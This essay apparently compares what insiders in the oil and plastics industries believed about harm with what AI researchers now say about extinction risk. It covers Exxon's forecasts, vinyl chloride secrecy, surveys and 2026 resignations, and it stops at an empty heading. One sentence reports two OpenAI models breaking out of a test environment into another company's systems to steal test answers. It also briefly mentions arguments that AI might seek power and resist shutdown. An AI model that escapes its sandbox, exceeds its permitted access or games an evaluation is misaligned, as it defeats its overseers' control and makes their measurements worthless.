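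Supran and Oreskes have interests too, since both have given expert input to lawsuits against the company and supported campaigns to get investors to sell their shares in fossil fuel companies. This matters little for the arithmetic, which anyone can check against the temperature record, but more for the claim that ExxonMobil "worked to deny" what it knew, because that is a claim about intentions. The 1982 briefing circulated widely among Exxon's managers, but Tillerson made his remark about models 33 years later. He may have known exactly what the company's scientists had found, or sincerely thought that climate models were poor. The 1988 memo is harder to excuse, because it was about what to tell people.

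*The clean energy claims of BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell*, a study of company reports, found that the two European companies were more open than the two American ones about the link between fossil fuels and climate change. Shell and BP had acknowledged it since 2010, though BP did so weakly at first. ExxonMobil acknowledged it in an annual report only in 2018, "indirectly and weakly", and dropped the point by 2020. Chevron conceded from 2011 to 2017 that fossil fuels add to greenhouse gases, then stopped mentioning it. All four sold the same product and could read the same science, so the difference probably came from what each company's investors, customers and governments expected to hear.

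### What petroleum professionals believed

Most people in the industry never saw an internal climate forecast. Surveys give some idea of what geologists and engineers believed about the causes of warming, but none covered extinction.

The best-known survey is by Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman, who invited 10,257 earth scientists to take it online in 2008. *The Consensus on the Consensus*, Kendall Zimmerman's thesis, is based on it. About 31% of those invited (3,146 people) completed the survey. One question was whether human activity is "a significant contributing factor" in changing global temperatures, and 82% of respondents said yes. The share was 97% (75 of 77) among climate scientists who mostly published on climate change, and 47% (48 of 103) among economic geologists, who study deposits worth extracting, such as oil, coal and metal ores.

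In Mongabay's *97% of climatologists say global warming is occurring and caused by humans* (2009), Doran called this group petroleum geologists and said their answers were "not too surprising". But some of them would have studied copper or gold. The sample was also only 103 people, so even if those who answered were typical of their specialty, the true share could be between about 37% and 56%.

More importantly, Doran and Kendall Zimmerman found the people they surveyed in a directory of university departments, state geological surveys and government laboratories. Most of the doubters therefore didn't work for oil companies, although their grants, consulting work and students' careers might have depended on them.

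About a decade later, another survey asked earth scientists about human-caused warming. Economic geologists were still the least convinced specialty, but 84.1% now agreed, according to LSU's *How has scientific agreement on the anthropogenic nature of climate change evolved*. Nearly all of the most expert climate scientists agreed, as before. Economic geologists' interest in oil and mining had presumably not changed much, so the stronger evidence may have persuaded many of them. Older doubters may also have retired, and different people may have chosen to answer.

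In 2012, Lianne Lefsrud and Renate Meyer published an analysis of survey answers from 1,077 professional engineers and geoscientists in Alberta, the center of Canada's oil business. They sorted most respondents into five groups by how they explained climate change and what they wanted done about it.

| Group | Share | Typical view |
|---|---|---|
| "Comply with Kyoto" | 36% | People are the main cause, and governments should act |
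| "Nature is overwhelming" | 24% | The changes are natural, and people have little influence on them |
| "Fatalists" | 17% | Causes are both human and natural, and there is little point in worrying |
| "Economic responsibility" | 10% | The cause is natural or unclear, and regulation would hurt the economy |
| "Regulation activists" | 5% | Causes are both human and natural, and regulation is worthwhile |

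The largest group blamed people for climate change and wanted action, even in a province that depends on oil, but it made up only about a third of respondents. The doubters tended to hold more senior jobs than those who wanted regulation, so an outsider who heard only from managers would have thought the profession more skeptical than it was. The survey covered volunteers from one province, so these shares may not hold for petroleum engineers elsewhere.

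### The petroleum geologists' association

The American Association of Petroleum Geologists (AAPG) argued for more than twenty years about what its members should say as a group.

In 1999 the American Association of Petroleum Geologists (AAPG) stated that projections of warming "fall well within documented natural variations in past climate", and it opposed taxing carbon. A past president later helped write a card for members to hand out to the public, which concluded that the main causes of climate change were "beyond the control of human beings". Both texts appear in *Members Can View Climate Card Online*, an article in the association's magazine, AAPG Explorer. The card received mixed reviews. The association also gave its journalism award to the novelist Michael Crichton, who had written a thriller that treats global warming as an exaggerated scare. eric (2006) called this "remarkable"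 in *AGU, AAPG and AMQUA* but doubted that the association's official position represented its members.

Lee Billingsley, president of the American Association of Petroleum Geologists (AAPG), admitted in a column that its climate position "is not supported by a significant number of our members and prospective members". Some members had already resigned over it. Lee Gerhard wrote in AAPG's *Committee to Study Climate Fact Sheet* that the position differed dramatically from those of all other professional societies. The Geological Society of America, for example, calls greenhouse gases from human activity the main drivers of recent warming.

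In January 2007 Billingsley appointed seven members to draft a new statement. They wrote that observations showed the planet had been warming since the 19th century and that models predicted more warming. The association posted the draft online and received 93 comments expressing a wide range of opinions. Billingsley and a committee on governmental affairs then wrote a revised version, according to AAPG Explorer's *Climate Cools with Revised Statements*. *Birthing a mouse is hard* (Rabett 2007) printed both versions of one passage side by side. In the final version, the association "respects" the opinions of other scientific bodies but adds that projected warming "could fall within well-documented natural variations". This was still weaker than its 1999 statement, which said that projected warming did fall within them.

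AAPG also set up a committee on climate change, but later closed it and published unusually frank reasons. The committee's unstated purpose had been to repair the association's image after "a public relations setback". Its leaders had asked whether taking a stand would help to find oil and gas, save jobs in petroleum geology or improve the association's image, and decided it would not. They also argued that climate change was "peripheral at best to our science", and that petroleum geologists as a group had no special knowledge of the atmosphere.

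This last argument is fair, and many AI researchers could say something similar about forecasting extinction. But the association was willing to speak about the atmosphere in 1999, when it wanted to oppose a carbon tax, and it cited the limits of its expertise only after its opinion had become embarrassing.

In 2019 the American Association of Petroleum Geologists (AAPG) polled its members on whether it should have a climate statement at all, and 55% said yes. It also concluded that members were almost evenly split on whether people have a significant effect on the climate, but the evidence for this was weak. According to the American Institute of Professional Geologists' *AAPG Climate Change Poll Results 2020*, the association inferred the split from members' written comments. Of the 3,226 people who took part, 183 clearly rejected human-caused climate change in their comments and 141 supported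 it. The split therefore reflects the views of about 10% of respondents, and perhaps 1% of the membership. People with strong opinions are also more likely to write comments. AAPG Explorer's *AAPG Climate Change Poll Results* reports that 63% of respondents were 60 or older and under 2% were 30 or younger.

Another AAPG poll asked members what position the association should take, and their answers were less divided. AAPG reported that 66% wanted it to say that people had played "only a partial role" in the latest warming, 15% wanted it to deny that people had caused the warming, and 4% wanted it to say that they had. But a member who believed that people were mainly responsible could still have preferred the vaguer wording to avoid conflict.

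The 2020 statement, reproduced in AAPG Explorer's *Announcing the AAPG Climate Statement*, seems to have been intended to keep the peace. In it the association shares the public's concern about climate change and promises to help reduce carbon emissions, but doesn't mention what has caused the warming. A later president wrote that some members had threatened to leave unless the leadership agreed with them about the climate. She replied, in AAPG Explorer's *AAPG's Position on Climate Change?*, that the association "could not possibly make everyone happy" and would be foolish to try. More recently, AAPG has been considering an updated statement. Its president wondered whether a climate statement would be too narrow, and complained that talk of "a pending existential crisis" had led to policies that made energy more expensive.

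### Why petroleum geologists doubted more

Training is one possible reason. Geologists spend their careers studying enormous natural changes in climate, so a degree or two of warming may seem small to them. Only 64% of meteorologists in the 2008 survey saw a significant human role in warming, although they have no obvious stake in oil. This suggests that people can doubt climate science simply because they work in a neighboring field and trust their own methods more. But only 36 meteorologists answered, so their result could easily be due to chance.

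Pressure from employers is another possible explanation. Exxon's climate scientists are the best evidence against a simple version of it, since the company paid them and they were still right about climate change. Most of the economic geologists in the 2008 survey got it wrong, though they didn't work for oil companies. An employer may have more control over what its staff say in public than over what they think, especially if it hired them to find out the truth.

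The doubters may also have been doubters before they entered the profession. A student who thinks oil is wrecking the climate is unlikely to become a petroleum geologist, and a geologist who comes to think so may leave. The association lost members this way over its position. Such departures make the profession more skeptical even if nobody who stays changes their mind.

Finally, people don't like to think that their life's work does harm. Lefsrud and Meyer interpreted much of what the Alberta professionals wrote as defending their profession and their own standing as experts. The association's recent president reminded readers that oil money had paid for much geoscience research and helped to create universities, "a fact often lost on today's academic researchers". This remark seems to reflect hurt pride more than concern about salary.

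The surveys can't separate these explanations because each recorded people's opinions only once. Researchers would have to survey geology students before they chose a career, and again after some had gone into oil and others into another field, such as groundwater. The job would be the likely cause if the two groups started with the same views and drifted apart, whereas a difference from the beginning would be self-selection.

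Whatever the cause, doubt was most common in the specialty closest to oil and mining, and it seems sincere, since the academics were surveyed anonymously. If AI researchers followed the same pattern, they would worry less about AI than outsiders with similar knowledge. But the AI experts in the 2022 tournament were more worried than the superforecasters, so AI doesn't seem to fit this pattern, although many of those experts had studied AI's risks rather than built AI systems.

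### Warming is not extinction

Unlike AI researchers, Exxon's scientists had a physical theory and a long record to work from, and others could check their forecasts within a few decades. Their success is a reason to trust company scientists who forecast something measurable, but it is weak evidence about whether to trust someone who puts the chance of human extinction at 5%.

Oil company scientists were also forecasting a smaller disaster than human extinction. Supran and colleagues note that Exxon's scientists warned executives of "potentially catastrophic" warming as early as 1977. In 1981 Roger Cohen, a scientist at Exxon, wrote in an internal memo that the effects might eventually be catastrophic for a substantial fraction of the world's population.

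An AIPG questionnaire is probably the closest that a survey of geologists has come to asking about extinction. It asked members to choose one of ten statements about climate change. The most alarming was that civilization "as we know it" would end in 10 to 12 years unless drastic worldwide measures began immediately. That statement stops short of extinction and includes a deadline and a demand for action, so a geologist who feared a collapse in 2100 would have had to choose a milder one.

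Still, the oil documents are useful evidence about extinction because many of them were never meant for the public. Journalists, historians and lawyers have spent years looking for the worst things that oil companies privately believed. They found accurate forecasts of warming and fears of catastrophe, but none of the warnings described here predicts the end of humanity. If a petroleum engineer today put the risk of extinction from oil at zero, there would be little reason to suspect that the industry privately believed otherwise, though the engineer's reassurances about the climate would deserve much less trust.

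## What the plastics industry and its scientists said about harm

Plastics are harder than oil to compare with AI. Oil does most of its climate damage through one gas, so Exxon's scientists could forecast its effect on temperature, and others later checked the forecast. Plastics are many different materials, and manufacturers mix thousands of additives into them. The gas that endangered workers in vinyl factories is a different problem from the softener in a child's toy or the bottle on a beach. The harms are often spread thinly over many people. Much of the evidence has come from universities and government laboratories rather than the industry, and a polymer chemist could spend a career improving water pipes without learning about any of it.

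### Vinyl chloride

The best-documented case is vinyl chloride, the gas used to make polyvinyl chloride (PVC). In 1954 the American chemical industry's trade association set a limit of 500 parts per million (ppm) for the gas in workplace air. *Vinyl chloride*, a chapter by Soffritti, Sass and colleagues in a European Environment Agency report on early warnings, describes how company scientists came to doubt that limit. In 1959 a toxicologist at Dow Chemical told another manufacturer, B. F. Goodrich, that 500 ppm would cause "appreciable injury" to full-time workers. Dow published its animal results in 1961, and its toxicologists recommended no more than 50 ppm. The legal American limit was still 500 ppm at the start of 1974.

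In 1964 John Creech, a physician who examined Goodrich's workers, found four with a rare and very painful disease that destroys bone in the fingers. Goodrich's medical director asked a doctor at another plant to find out "as quietly as possible" whether workers there had it too. Two years later, company doctors from Europe and America learned at a private meeting that 6% of the workers who cleaned the vats had the disease. Goodrich's researchers wrote up 31 cases in 1967. Creech later testified that they named vinyl chloride as the cause in a draft but not in the final version.

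In 1970 P. L. Viola, an Italian company doctor, publicly reported the first sign that vinyl chloride might cause cancer. He told a congress in Houston that rats had developed tumors after breathing it. But his rats had breathed 30,000 ppm, 60 times the workplace limit, so manufacturers could hope that the result didn't apply to their workers. Several European companies then helped pay for larger experiments by Cesare Maltoni in Bologna. By November 1972 Maltoni had found cancers in animals at 250 ppm, half the limit.

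American manufacturers had signed an agreement to keep Maltoni's results confidential. When the companies met in Washington that month, an official of the British company ICI refused to discuss the research until everyone had cleared the tables of note paper. In January 1973 a US government agency ordered companies to hand over what they knew about the hazards of vinyl chloride. Industry representatives met the agency in July and mentioned the tumors Viola had found at 30,000 ppm, but not those Maltoni had found at 250 ppm. Maltoni had presented early results at a conference in Bologna that April, but regulators don't seem to have noticed.

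Goodrich told the government on January 22, 1974, that it was investigating the deaths of three workers at its plant in Louisville, Kentucky. All three had died of angiosarcoma of the liver, though Creech had identified four such deaths since 1968. About 25 Americans a year developed this cancer, out of more than 200 million. At that rate, a plant with 500 workers would have about one case every 17,000 years.

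The danger was obvious because the cancer was so rare. Four extra deaths from heart disease would probably have gone unnoticed, and even a large study can miss an increase in a common illness. The industry commissioned a large study, which found that vinyl workers died at 75% of the rate expected for American men. But people with jobs are healthier than average, and the study left out about three-quarters of the workers with the longest exposure. Another investigator, Joseph Wagoner, counted only people exposed for more than 15 years and found 57% more cancer deaths than expected.

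The government cut the limit to 50 ppm in April 1974 and soon afterward to 1 ppm. The industry, which had said too little about the danger to its workers, had warned that the stricter limit could cost $90 billion and two million jobs. A later analysis put the cost at $278 million, less than a three-hundredth of the forecast.

Once the deaths were public, company scientists discussed the evidence openly. Duck (1975), who worked for BP, summarized it in a cancer journal article, *Vinyl chloride carcinogenesis*, and reported tumors in animals exposed to as little as 50 ppm of vinyl chloride.

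#### The dispute between historians

Much of this story comes from *Deceit and Denial*, a 2002 book by the historians Gerald Markowitz and David Rosner. Soffritti and colleagues cite it for many of the private letters and meetings, so their chapter does not independently confirm the book's account. The documents came from a lawsuit by the widow of a chemical worker. In one from 1973, the trade association worried that concealing the link to cancer "could be construed as evidence of an illegal conspiracy". Markowitz told PBS that the industry wanted to keep the story "as quiet as possible for as long as possible".

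Markowitz was an expert witness in another worker's lawsuit against chemical companies, and the companies hired the business historian Philip Scranton to criticize the book. The Nation's *Cancer, Chemicals and History* describes the 41-page critique in which Scranton accused Markowitz of quoting selectively and of writing about "the industry" when there were only individual companies. Scranton also objected that Markowitz had known who the manuscript's reviewers were and had suggested some of them. The companies' lawyers subpoenaed five of the reviewers.

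The complaint about reviewers seems weak, because university presses often ask authors to suggest reviewers, and eight people reviewed this book instead of the usual two or three. Scranton had a better point about individual companies, since Dow published its animal data and Goodrich eventually disclosed the deaths. But the companies also acted together through their trade association, and Dow signed the secrecy agreement. Markowitz and Rosner replied in History News Network's *The Chemical Industry's Attack on Historians* that their critics treated any gap in the evidence as a reason to reach no conclusion, and promised to post the documents so other scholars could judge.

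In the 1970s, the industry's defenders also pointed out that American companies had published the basic toxicity data and that European companies had helped pay for the cancer research. Both claims are true, and companies often keep preliminary results confidential. Confidentiality is much harder to excuse, though, when workers may legally breathe twice the dose that gave animals cancer.

The argument over whether vinyl chloride causes cancers outside the liver went on for decades. *Vinyl Chloride* (Sass, Castleman and Wallinga, 2005) accused the US Environmental Protection Agency of downplaying these cancers in a review that the industry had helped to draft. *Vinyl Chloride and U.S. EPA Research* (Price, 2005), a reply for the American Chemistry Council, said the earlier paper had ignored newer studies supporting the agency.

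The vinyl chloride case shows that an industry can keep quiet about serious harm that its own doctors and toxicologists know about. Plastics companies were more secretive about it than Exxon was about its climate research, much of which appeared in journals. But the harm was far smaller than extinction. A registry recorded 103 cases of the cancer linked to vinyl chloride among workers in various countries between 1974 and 1983.

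### Recycling

Critics accuse plastics companies of promoting recycling as a solution to plastic waste when they didn't believe it was one. The Center for Climate Integrity's *New Report Makes the Case for Legal Action Over the Fraud* (2024) announced a collection of industry documents and called the promotion of plastic recycling a decades-long campaign of fraud. One document from the 1980s stated that recycling "cannot be considered a permanent solid waste solution". E&E News quotes an Eastman Chemical employee who told an industry conference in 1994 that people would probably come to realize that recycling would not solve the waste problem. The same year, an Exxon Chemical executive said that his company was committed to the activities of recycling but not to the results, a remark that also appears in PBS's *The plastic problem*.

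Meanwhile, the industry paid for advertisements that presented recycling as an answer to plastic waste. Those who doubted this had good reasons. Different plastics don't melt together well, so someone has to sort them, and the material usually gets worse each time it is recycled. New plastic is often cheaper. According to PBS, 5% to 6% of American plastic gets recycled.

Ross Eisenberg, who heads the trade group America's Plastic Makers, told New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) that the report relied on "outdated, decades-old technologies" and misrepresented the industry's current work. His group wants all American plastic packaging to be reused, recycled or recovered by 2040. Recycling organizations responded by pointing to the plastic they already keep out of landfills (Heffernan, 2024). The Center for Climate Integrity (2025) followed up with a report on "advanced" recycling, which uses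 heat or chemicals to break plastic down, and argued that industry insiders admit that this method has limits too.

The documents are good evidence that some insiders doubted recycling would work on a large scale, but weaker evidence of fraud, which requires that the people making the public claims knew they were false. The Eastman employee was speaking at a conference, which suggests the doubts were not a secret. Someone could also believe that recycling works for drink bottles and doubt that it will ever work for most other plastic. The Exxon remark is more damaging because it concerns what the company intended to do.

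California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued ExxonMobil in September 2024. The state alleged that the company had misled the public for decades about recycling, and that its advanced recycling program turned waste mostly into fuel and other products rather than new plastic. ExxonMobil replied that advanced recycling works and that California's officials had long known their own recycling system was failing. In January 2025 the company sued Bonta and several environmental groups for defamation.

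A ruling in Baltimore shows one difficulty for such lawsuits. The city had asked PepsiCo, Coca-Cola and others to pay for cleaning up plastic litter. In *Plastic pollution is putting an old legal doctrine to a new test*, Winters (2026) reports that a judge ruled in the summer of 2026 that companies selling a lawful product shouldn't be liable when other people misuse it. That decision does not bind California's courts. California's case also differs because it alleges deception, and a company could have lied about what would happen to its plastic even if it isn't responsible for the litter.

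### What toxicologists believed

Executives and trade groups made most of the industry's public claims. Surveys of toxicologists are a better guide to what scientists believed, although they cover chemicals in general and don't mention extinction. Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Paul Slovic published the first survey in 1992. *Intuitive Toxicology*, a shorter version by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, describes the answers of 170 members of the Society of Toxicology and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. The toxicologists were much less worried about chemicals than the public, and those who worked in industry were less worried than those at universities or in government.

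The difference was clearest in their answers about animal studies. The table shows the share of toxicologists who agreed that if a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure it will cause cancer in humans. The Canadian results come from *Intuitive Toxicology II* and the British ones from *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (1996), both by Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues.

| Survey | Toxicologists who answered | Industry | University | Government |
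|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, published 1992 | 170 | 22% | 49% | 53% |
| Canada, 1993 | 150 of 490 | 42% | 58% | 56% |
| Britain, 1994 | 312 of 857 | 30% | 39% | 35% |

Industry toxicologists seem to have trusted animal tests less when the results showed harm. In Britain, 52% of them agreed that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's, compared with 37% of academics. When they were asked specifically about animals that had developed cancer, agreement fell to 30% among industry toxicologists but hardly changed among academics.

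Self-interest is the obvious explanation, but there are others. Industry toxicologists did more testing, so they may have known more about its faults. Of all the British respondents, 86% agreed that some animal studies overestimate the risk because they produce cancers that occur only at high doses, though animal tests had correctly indicated that vinyl chloride could cause cancer in people. Women also tended to rate risks higher than men did, and they made up 38% of the academics but 23% of the industry group. The Canadian survey had at most 60 people in each group and, according to its authors, couldn't separate the effect of an employer from differences in experience. Still, industry toxicologists were the most doubtful in all three countries.

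People higher up in the industry may have been even less worried. *Judgments of Chemical Risks* (Mertz, Slovic and Purchase, 1998) surveyed 19 senior managers of a large British chemical company and found that they saw less risk than British toxicologists did. Nineteen managers from one company are too few to represent an industry, but the result fits the idea that people judge a product more favorably the more they depend on it.

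AI researchers don't follow this pattern. Those in industry and those at universities gave the same median estimate of the risk, although the survey underrepresents senior scientists at big companies.

### Falling sperm counts

The closest thing to a prediction of extinction from plastics comes from Shanna Swan, an epidemiologist outside the industry who studies how chemicals affect reproduction. In the subtitle of her 2021 book *Count Down*, she warns that the modern world is "Imperiling the Future of the Human Race".

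Swan's main suspects include phthalates, which can interfere with hormones. In 2005 she and her colleagues reported that mothers with more phthalates in their urine during pregnancy tended to have sons with subtle differences in genital development. In 2017 Hagai Levine, Swan and others combined 185 studies of nearly 43,000 men. They estimated that average sperm concentration among Western men not selected for their fertility fell from 99 million per milliliter in 1973 to 47.1 million in 2011.

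Swan told interviewers that if the trend continued, the typical count would reach zero in 2045, though she called the extrapolation speculative. The date comes from extending a straight line:

- The average fell by 51.9 million in 38 years, or about 1.37 million a year.
- At that rate, the remaining 47.1 million would last another 34 years or so, until about 2045.

But the same two averages also fit a decline by a constant percentage, just under 2% a year. On that curve the average would be about 24 million in 2045 and would never reach zero. Fertility would suffer, but most men could still have children, since about one in twenty recent fathers has a count below 16 million. We can't tell from the data which curve the average will follow, because neither curve describes how the chemicals are supposed to work.

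The straight line also makes little biological sense as it approaches zero. Nobody can have a negative sperm count, so the average can reach zero only if every man has none. Sperm counts vary widely, and the men who could still have children would father the next generation. Even if fertility collapsed suddenly, everyone would still be alive, and doctors would have decades to respond with stored sperm and other treatments.

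Scientists also disagree about whether sperm counts are really falling. In a 2022 update, Levine, Swan and colleagues added studies from Asia, Africa and Latin America. They found that counts had fallen there too, and that the worldwide decline had sped up since 2000. Critics reply that laboratories have changed how they count sperm, and that the few men who agree to give a sample may not be typical. A Danish team that used consistent methods to test young men every year from 1996 to 2016 found no overall decline, but its study began too late to rule out an earlier one.

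In 2021 Marion Boulicault and colleagues argued that sperm counts may vary widely without harming fertility, and that there is no reason to treat Western men of the 1970s as the healthy standard for everyone. Even if counts have halved, plastics may explain only part of the change, because obesity, smoking or other chemicals could also be responsible.

Phthalates may still be harmful. A real fall in sperm counts would matter even if it stopped well short of zero, and Swan may be right that chemicals contribute to one. But her alarming prediction about 2045 went beyond the evidence, even though she is an expert on the hazard. AI researchers who predict extinction also go far beyond anything they have measured, though they don't usually do it by extending a trend line to zero.

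### Microplastics in the body

A more recent argument is about how much plastic is in people's bodies. In 2025, researchers led by a team at the University of New Mexico reported that plastic made up about 0.5% of the weight of brain samples from people who died in 2024, about 50% more than in samples from 2016. News reports presented this as a plastic spoon's worth of plastic in every brain.

The researchers dissolved the tissue, heated what was left until it broke apart and identified the fragments. Polyethylene, the most common plastic, is a long chain of carbon and hydrogen. Many fat molecules contain similar chains, which can break into some of the same fragments. The brain contains a lot of fat, and the instrument may count any that remains in the sample as plastic. Cassandra Rauert and colleagues tested this kind of analysis on human blood and concluded in 2025 that it was not yet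 suitable for measuring polyethylene or PVC. Samples can also pick up plastic from laboratory air, containers and gloves.

The New Mexico team also photographed what appeared to be tiny shards of plastic in the tissue. The critics doubt the reported amounts, but they don't claim that our bodies contain no plastic. Plastics companies benefit from that doubt, as oil companies benefited from doubts about climate models, but here some of the sharpest criticism has come from chemists who study plastic pollution. Laboratories could settle much of the argument by testing the same set of samples, some with a known amount of plastic added and some with only fat. They would still have to find out whether the plastic does any harm.

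## How a field's norms shape what its members say in public

The number of public warnings about a technology is a poor measure of how many people fear it. Toxicologists and petroleum geologists both held opinions that they shared in surveys or with colleagues but seldom expressed the same way in public. AI researchers now say things openly that few of them would have said ten years ago, and it isn't clear how much of this is because they changed their minds.

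### From private belief to public speech

Several things can keep people who privately fear a technology from saying so publicly as members of the field. Those who expect a disaster may never join, or may leave. Those in the field may not see the danger as something a serious member of their profession can raise. Their employer may discourage them from speaking, and they may lose money, friends or a career if they do. Many also won't speak until others have.

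Suppose 10,000 people work in a field and 2,000 of them privately think it is dangerous. Of those 2,000, 50% consider the danger a proper subject for their profession. Of that group, 50% have employers who would tolerate a warning, and 20% of those with tolerant employers would accept the personal consequences of giving one, so 100 people speak publicly. In a second field with the same private beliefs, the shares might be 90%, 90% and 50%, and 810 people would speak. An outsider who counted warnings would think worry was about eight times as common in the second field.

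Profession and employer are also linked to what people believe. In 1993 Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith published a survey of 1,011 scientists and engineers about environmental risks, especially nuclear waste. Life scientists saw more danger in nuclear energy and its waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Whatever their field, scientists at universities and in state or local government saw greater risks than those who worked for federal organizations or private research laboratories, or as business consultants. As with the petroleum geologists, the job may have changed people's minds or attracted people who already held those views.

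AI only partly fits this pattern. Researchers in industry and at universities gave the same median probability of extinction or disempowerment in the AI Impacts survey. But O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely to say the public worries too much about AI. They were also more likely to name hype as their main worry (7% against 4%), even though their employers benefit from it.

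When people wait for others to act first, a small difference between two groups can lead to very different outcomes. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each of whom will join a riot once a certain number of others have. One person needs nobody else to start, the next needs one other, the next needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second joins in, and soon all 100 are rioting. If the person who needed one other needs two instead, the riot stops at a single rioter, although the other 99 people are unchanged. If warnings spread in the same way, many staff could speak out at one laboratory and almost none at another, even if their views were nearly identical.

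### The certainty trough

Working close to a technology can also make people less sure of it. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described this in *Inventing Accuracy*, his 1990 book about nuclear missile guidance. The engineers who built guidance systems knew how many assumptions went into a figure for a missile's accuracy, so they had doubts about it. Officials who used or promoted the missiles hadn't seen those assumptions up close and trusted the figure. The strongest doubters were people hostile to the program or committed to a rival, such as supporters of bomber aircraft. MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough because uncertainty was lowest among people at a middle distance from the work.

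O'Donovan and colleagues use MacKenzie's idea of a "certainty trough" to predict that researchers closest to AI will be less certain about it than people one step away. They infer that we should be skeptical of anyone who assesses a technology while having a political or financial stake in it. They conclude that their survey supports the prediction, but it is a weak test. The survey found that researchers disagree with one another, though each of them could still be certain of their own view. It also didn't compare researchers with the managers and salespeople MacKenzie would expect to be more certain. Its main comparison is with the British public, 28% of whom thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, against 9% of the researchers. Most of the public neither makes AI nor promotes it, so this comparison doesn't test MacKenzie's idea.

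If the trough does exist in AI, it could help explain why so many researchers, who know how poorly anyone understands these systems, refuse to put the chance of extinction at zero. But doubt can also make researchers less afraid of extinction, because AI has to become extremely capable before it can kill everyone. A researcher who watches models fail at simple tasks all day may doubt that they will ever become that capable. In the same survey, 5% of those who thought human-level AI was inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who thought it wasn't. Those who thought it wasn't inevitable were five times as likely as the others to worry about hype.

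Samuel Marks's remark that senior staff are the most concerned is harder to reconcile with the trough if promotion takes people away from daily research. Promotion may not have that effect at AI companies, because many senior people there are researchers who see new models first.

### How the subject became respectable in AI

In *Facing ai extinction*, the AI researcher Krueger blames culture and history, rather than evidence, for his field's long reluctance to raise the risk of extinction. He recalls that before 2012 he knew the arguments that AI might seek power and resist shutdown, but assumed that his colleagues had good reasons not to worry. After ten years in the field, he decided that they mostly didn't. Because several rounds of hype had come to nothing, researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded and had turned to narrower problems such as self-driving cars.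 When outsiders raised the question again, researchers dismissed it as science fiction, though Krueger found that many of them didn't know the arguments. The subject was also easy to dismiss because no safe experiment can show whether an AI system would kill everyone.

This is one man's account, and he believes the danger is real, so he was unlikely to conclude that his colleagues had been right. His account does fit a survey in which only about a fifth of AI experts had heard of instrumental convergence. The reaction also extended beyond scientists. Krueger describes a White House press secretary who couldn't help laughing when a reporter asked whether it was crazy to worry that everyone on Earth would die because of AI.

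The 2023 statement on extinction risk made the subject much easier to raise, but employees could still lose a lot of money for criticizing their company. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to disparage it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's shares, and OpenAI released former employees from the promise. The next month 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published a letter asking AI companies to stop using such agreements.

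While OpenAI's non-disparagement terms were in force, outsiders could not tell whether a former employee who stayed quiet had no complaints or had signed an agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign showed how much he cared, and that others might be quiet because they had signed.

By July 2026 the heads of the companies were signing too. *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' petition for tools to slow AI down, eventually listed 1,171 signatories on its website, including chief scientists at OpenAI and Meta. (Other counts vary because people kept signing.) *Pacing the Frontier* said that AI research might soon automate itself and race "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems".

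John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the petition "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. A fact is common knowledge when everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. Two engineers at rival companies could each want a slowdown while assuming that the other would ridicule the idea. Both can learn of their mistake at the same time from a list of names, and nobody on the list has to be the first to speak out.

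The signers had also just been alarmed by an incident in which two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to their test. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Krueger's guess that for many signers the motive was "just a general sense of uneasiness". Peter Wildeford, a policy specialist who had talked to many of the signers, said they didn't want a pause. The petition's text never mentions extinction. It is therefore good evidence that worry about losing control had become normal at these companies, but not that its 1,171 signers expected extinction. Some signers went further in their own comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race".

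### The warnings of September 2026

On the evening of September 8, Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years, mostly at OpenAI, on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training an AI model. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduced his posts the same night. Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He thought the world might need a temporary ban on making models more capable, and that the last stage of the race "should not be launched from a private company's Slack". He asked other researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

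His criticism of the companies was milder than many readers supposed. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he called their safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, but never called it fake. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He worried that it would, and thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China was helping people justify pushing ahead.

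Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but this time people still working at Anthropic agreed in public. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and added that the company had no plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Marks wrote, in a personal capacity, that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

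Dario Amodei then told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him" (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). But in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed much milder measures than a ban. Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, and he hoped that first the democracies and then the whole world would coordinate on the pace of progress. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". paddo, a software blogger, concluded that the two men agreed about the danger but disagreed about who should control the technology.

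Politicians responded within days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Later that month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported a poll in which most Americans worried that AI would harm people on its own initiative and wanted to slow it down rather than stop it.

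#### The criticism

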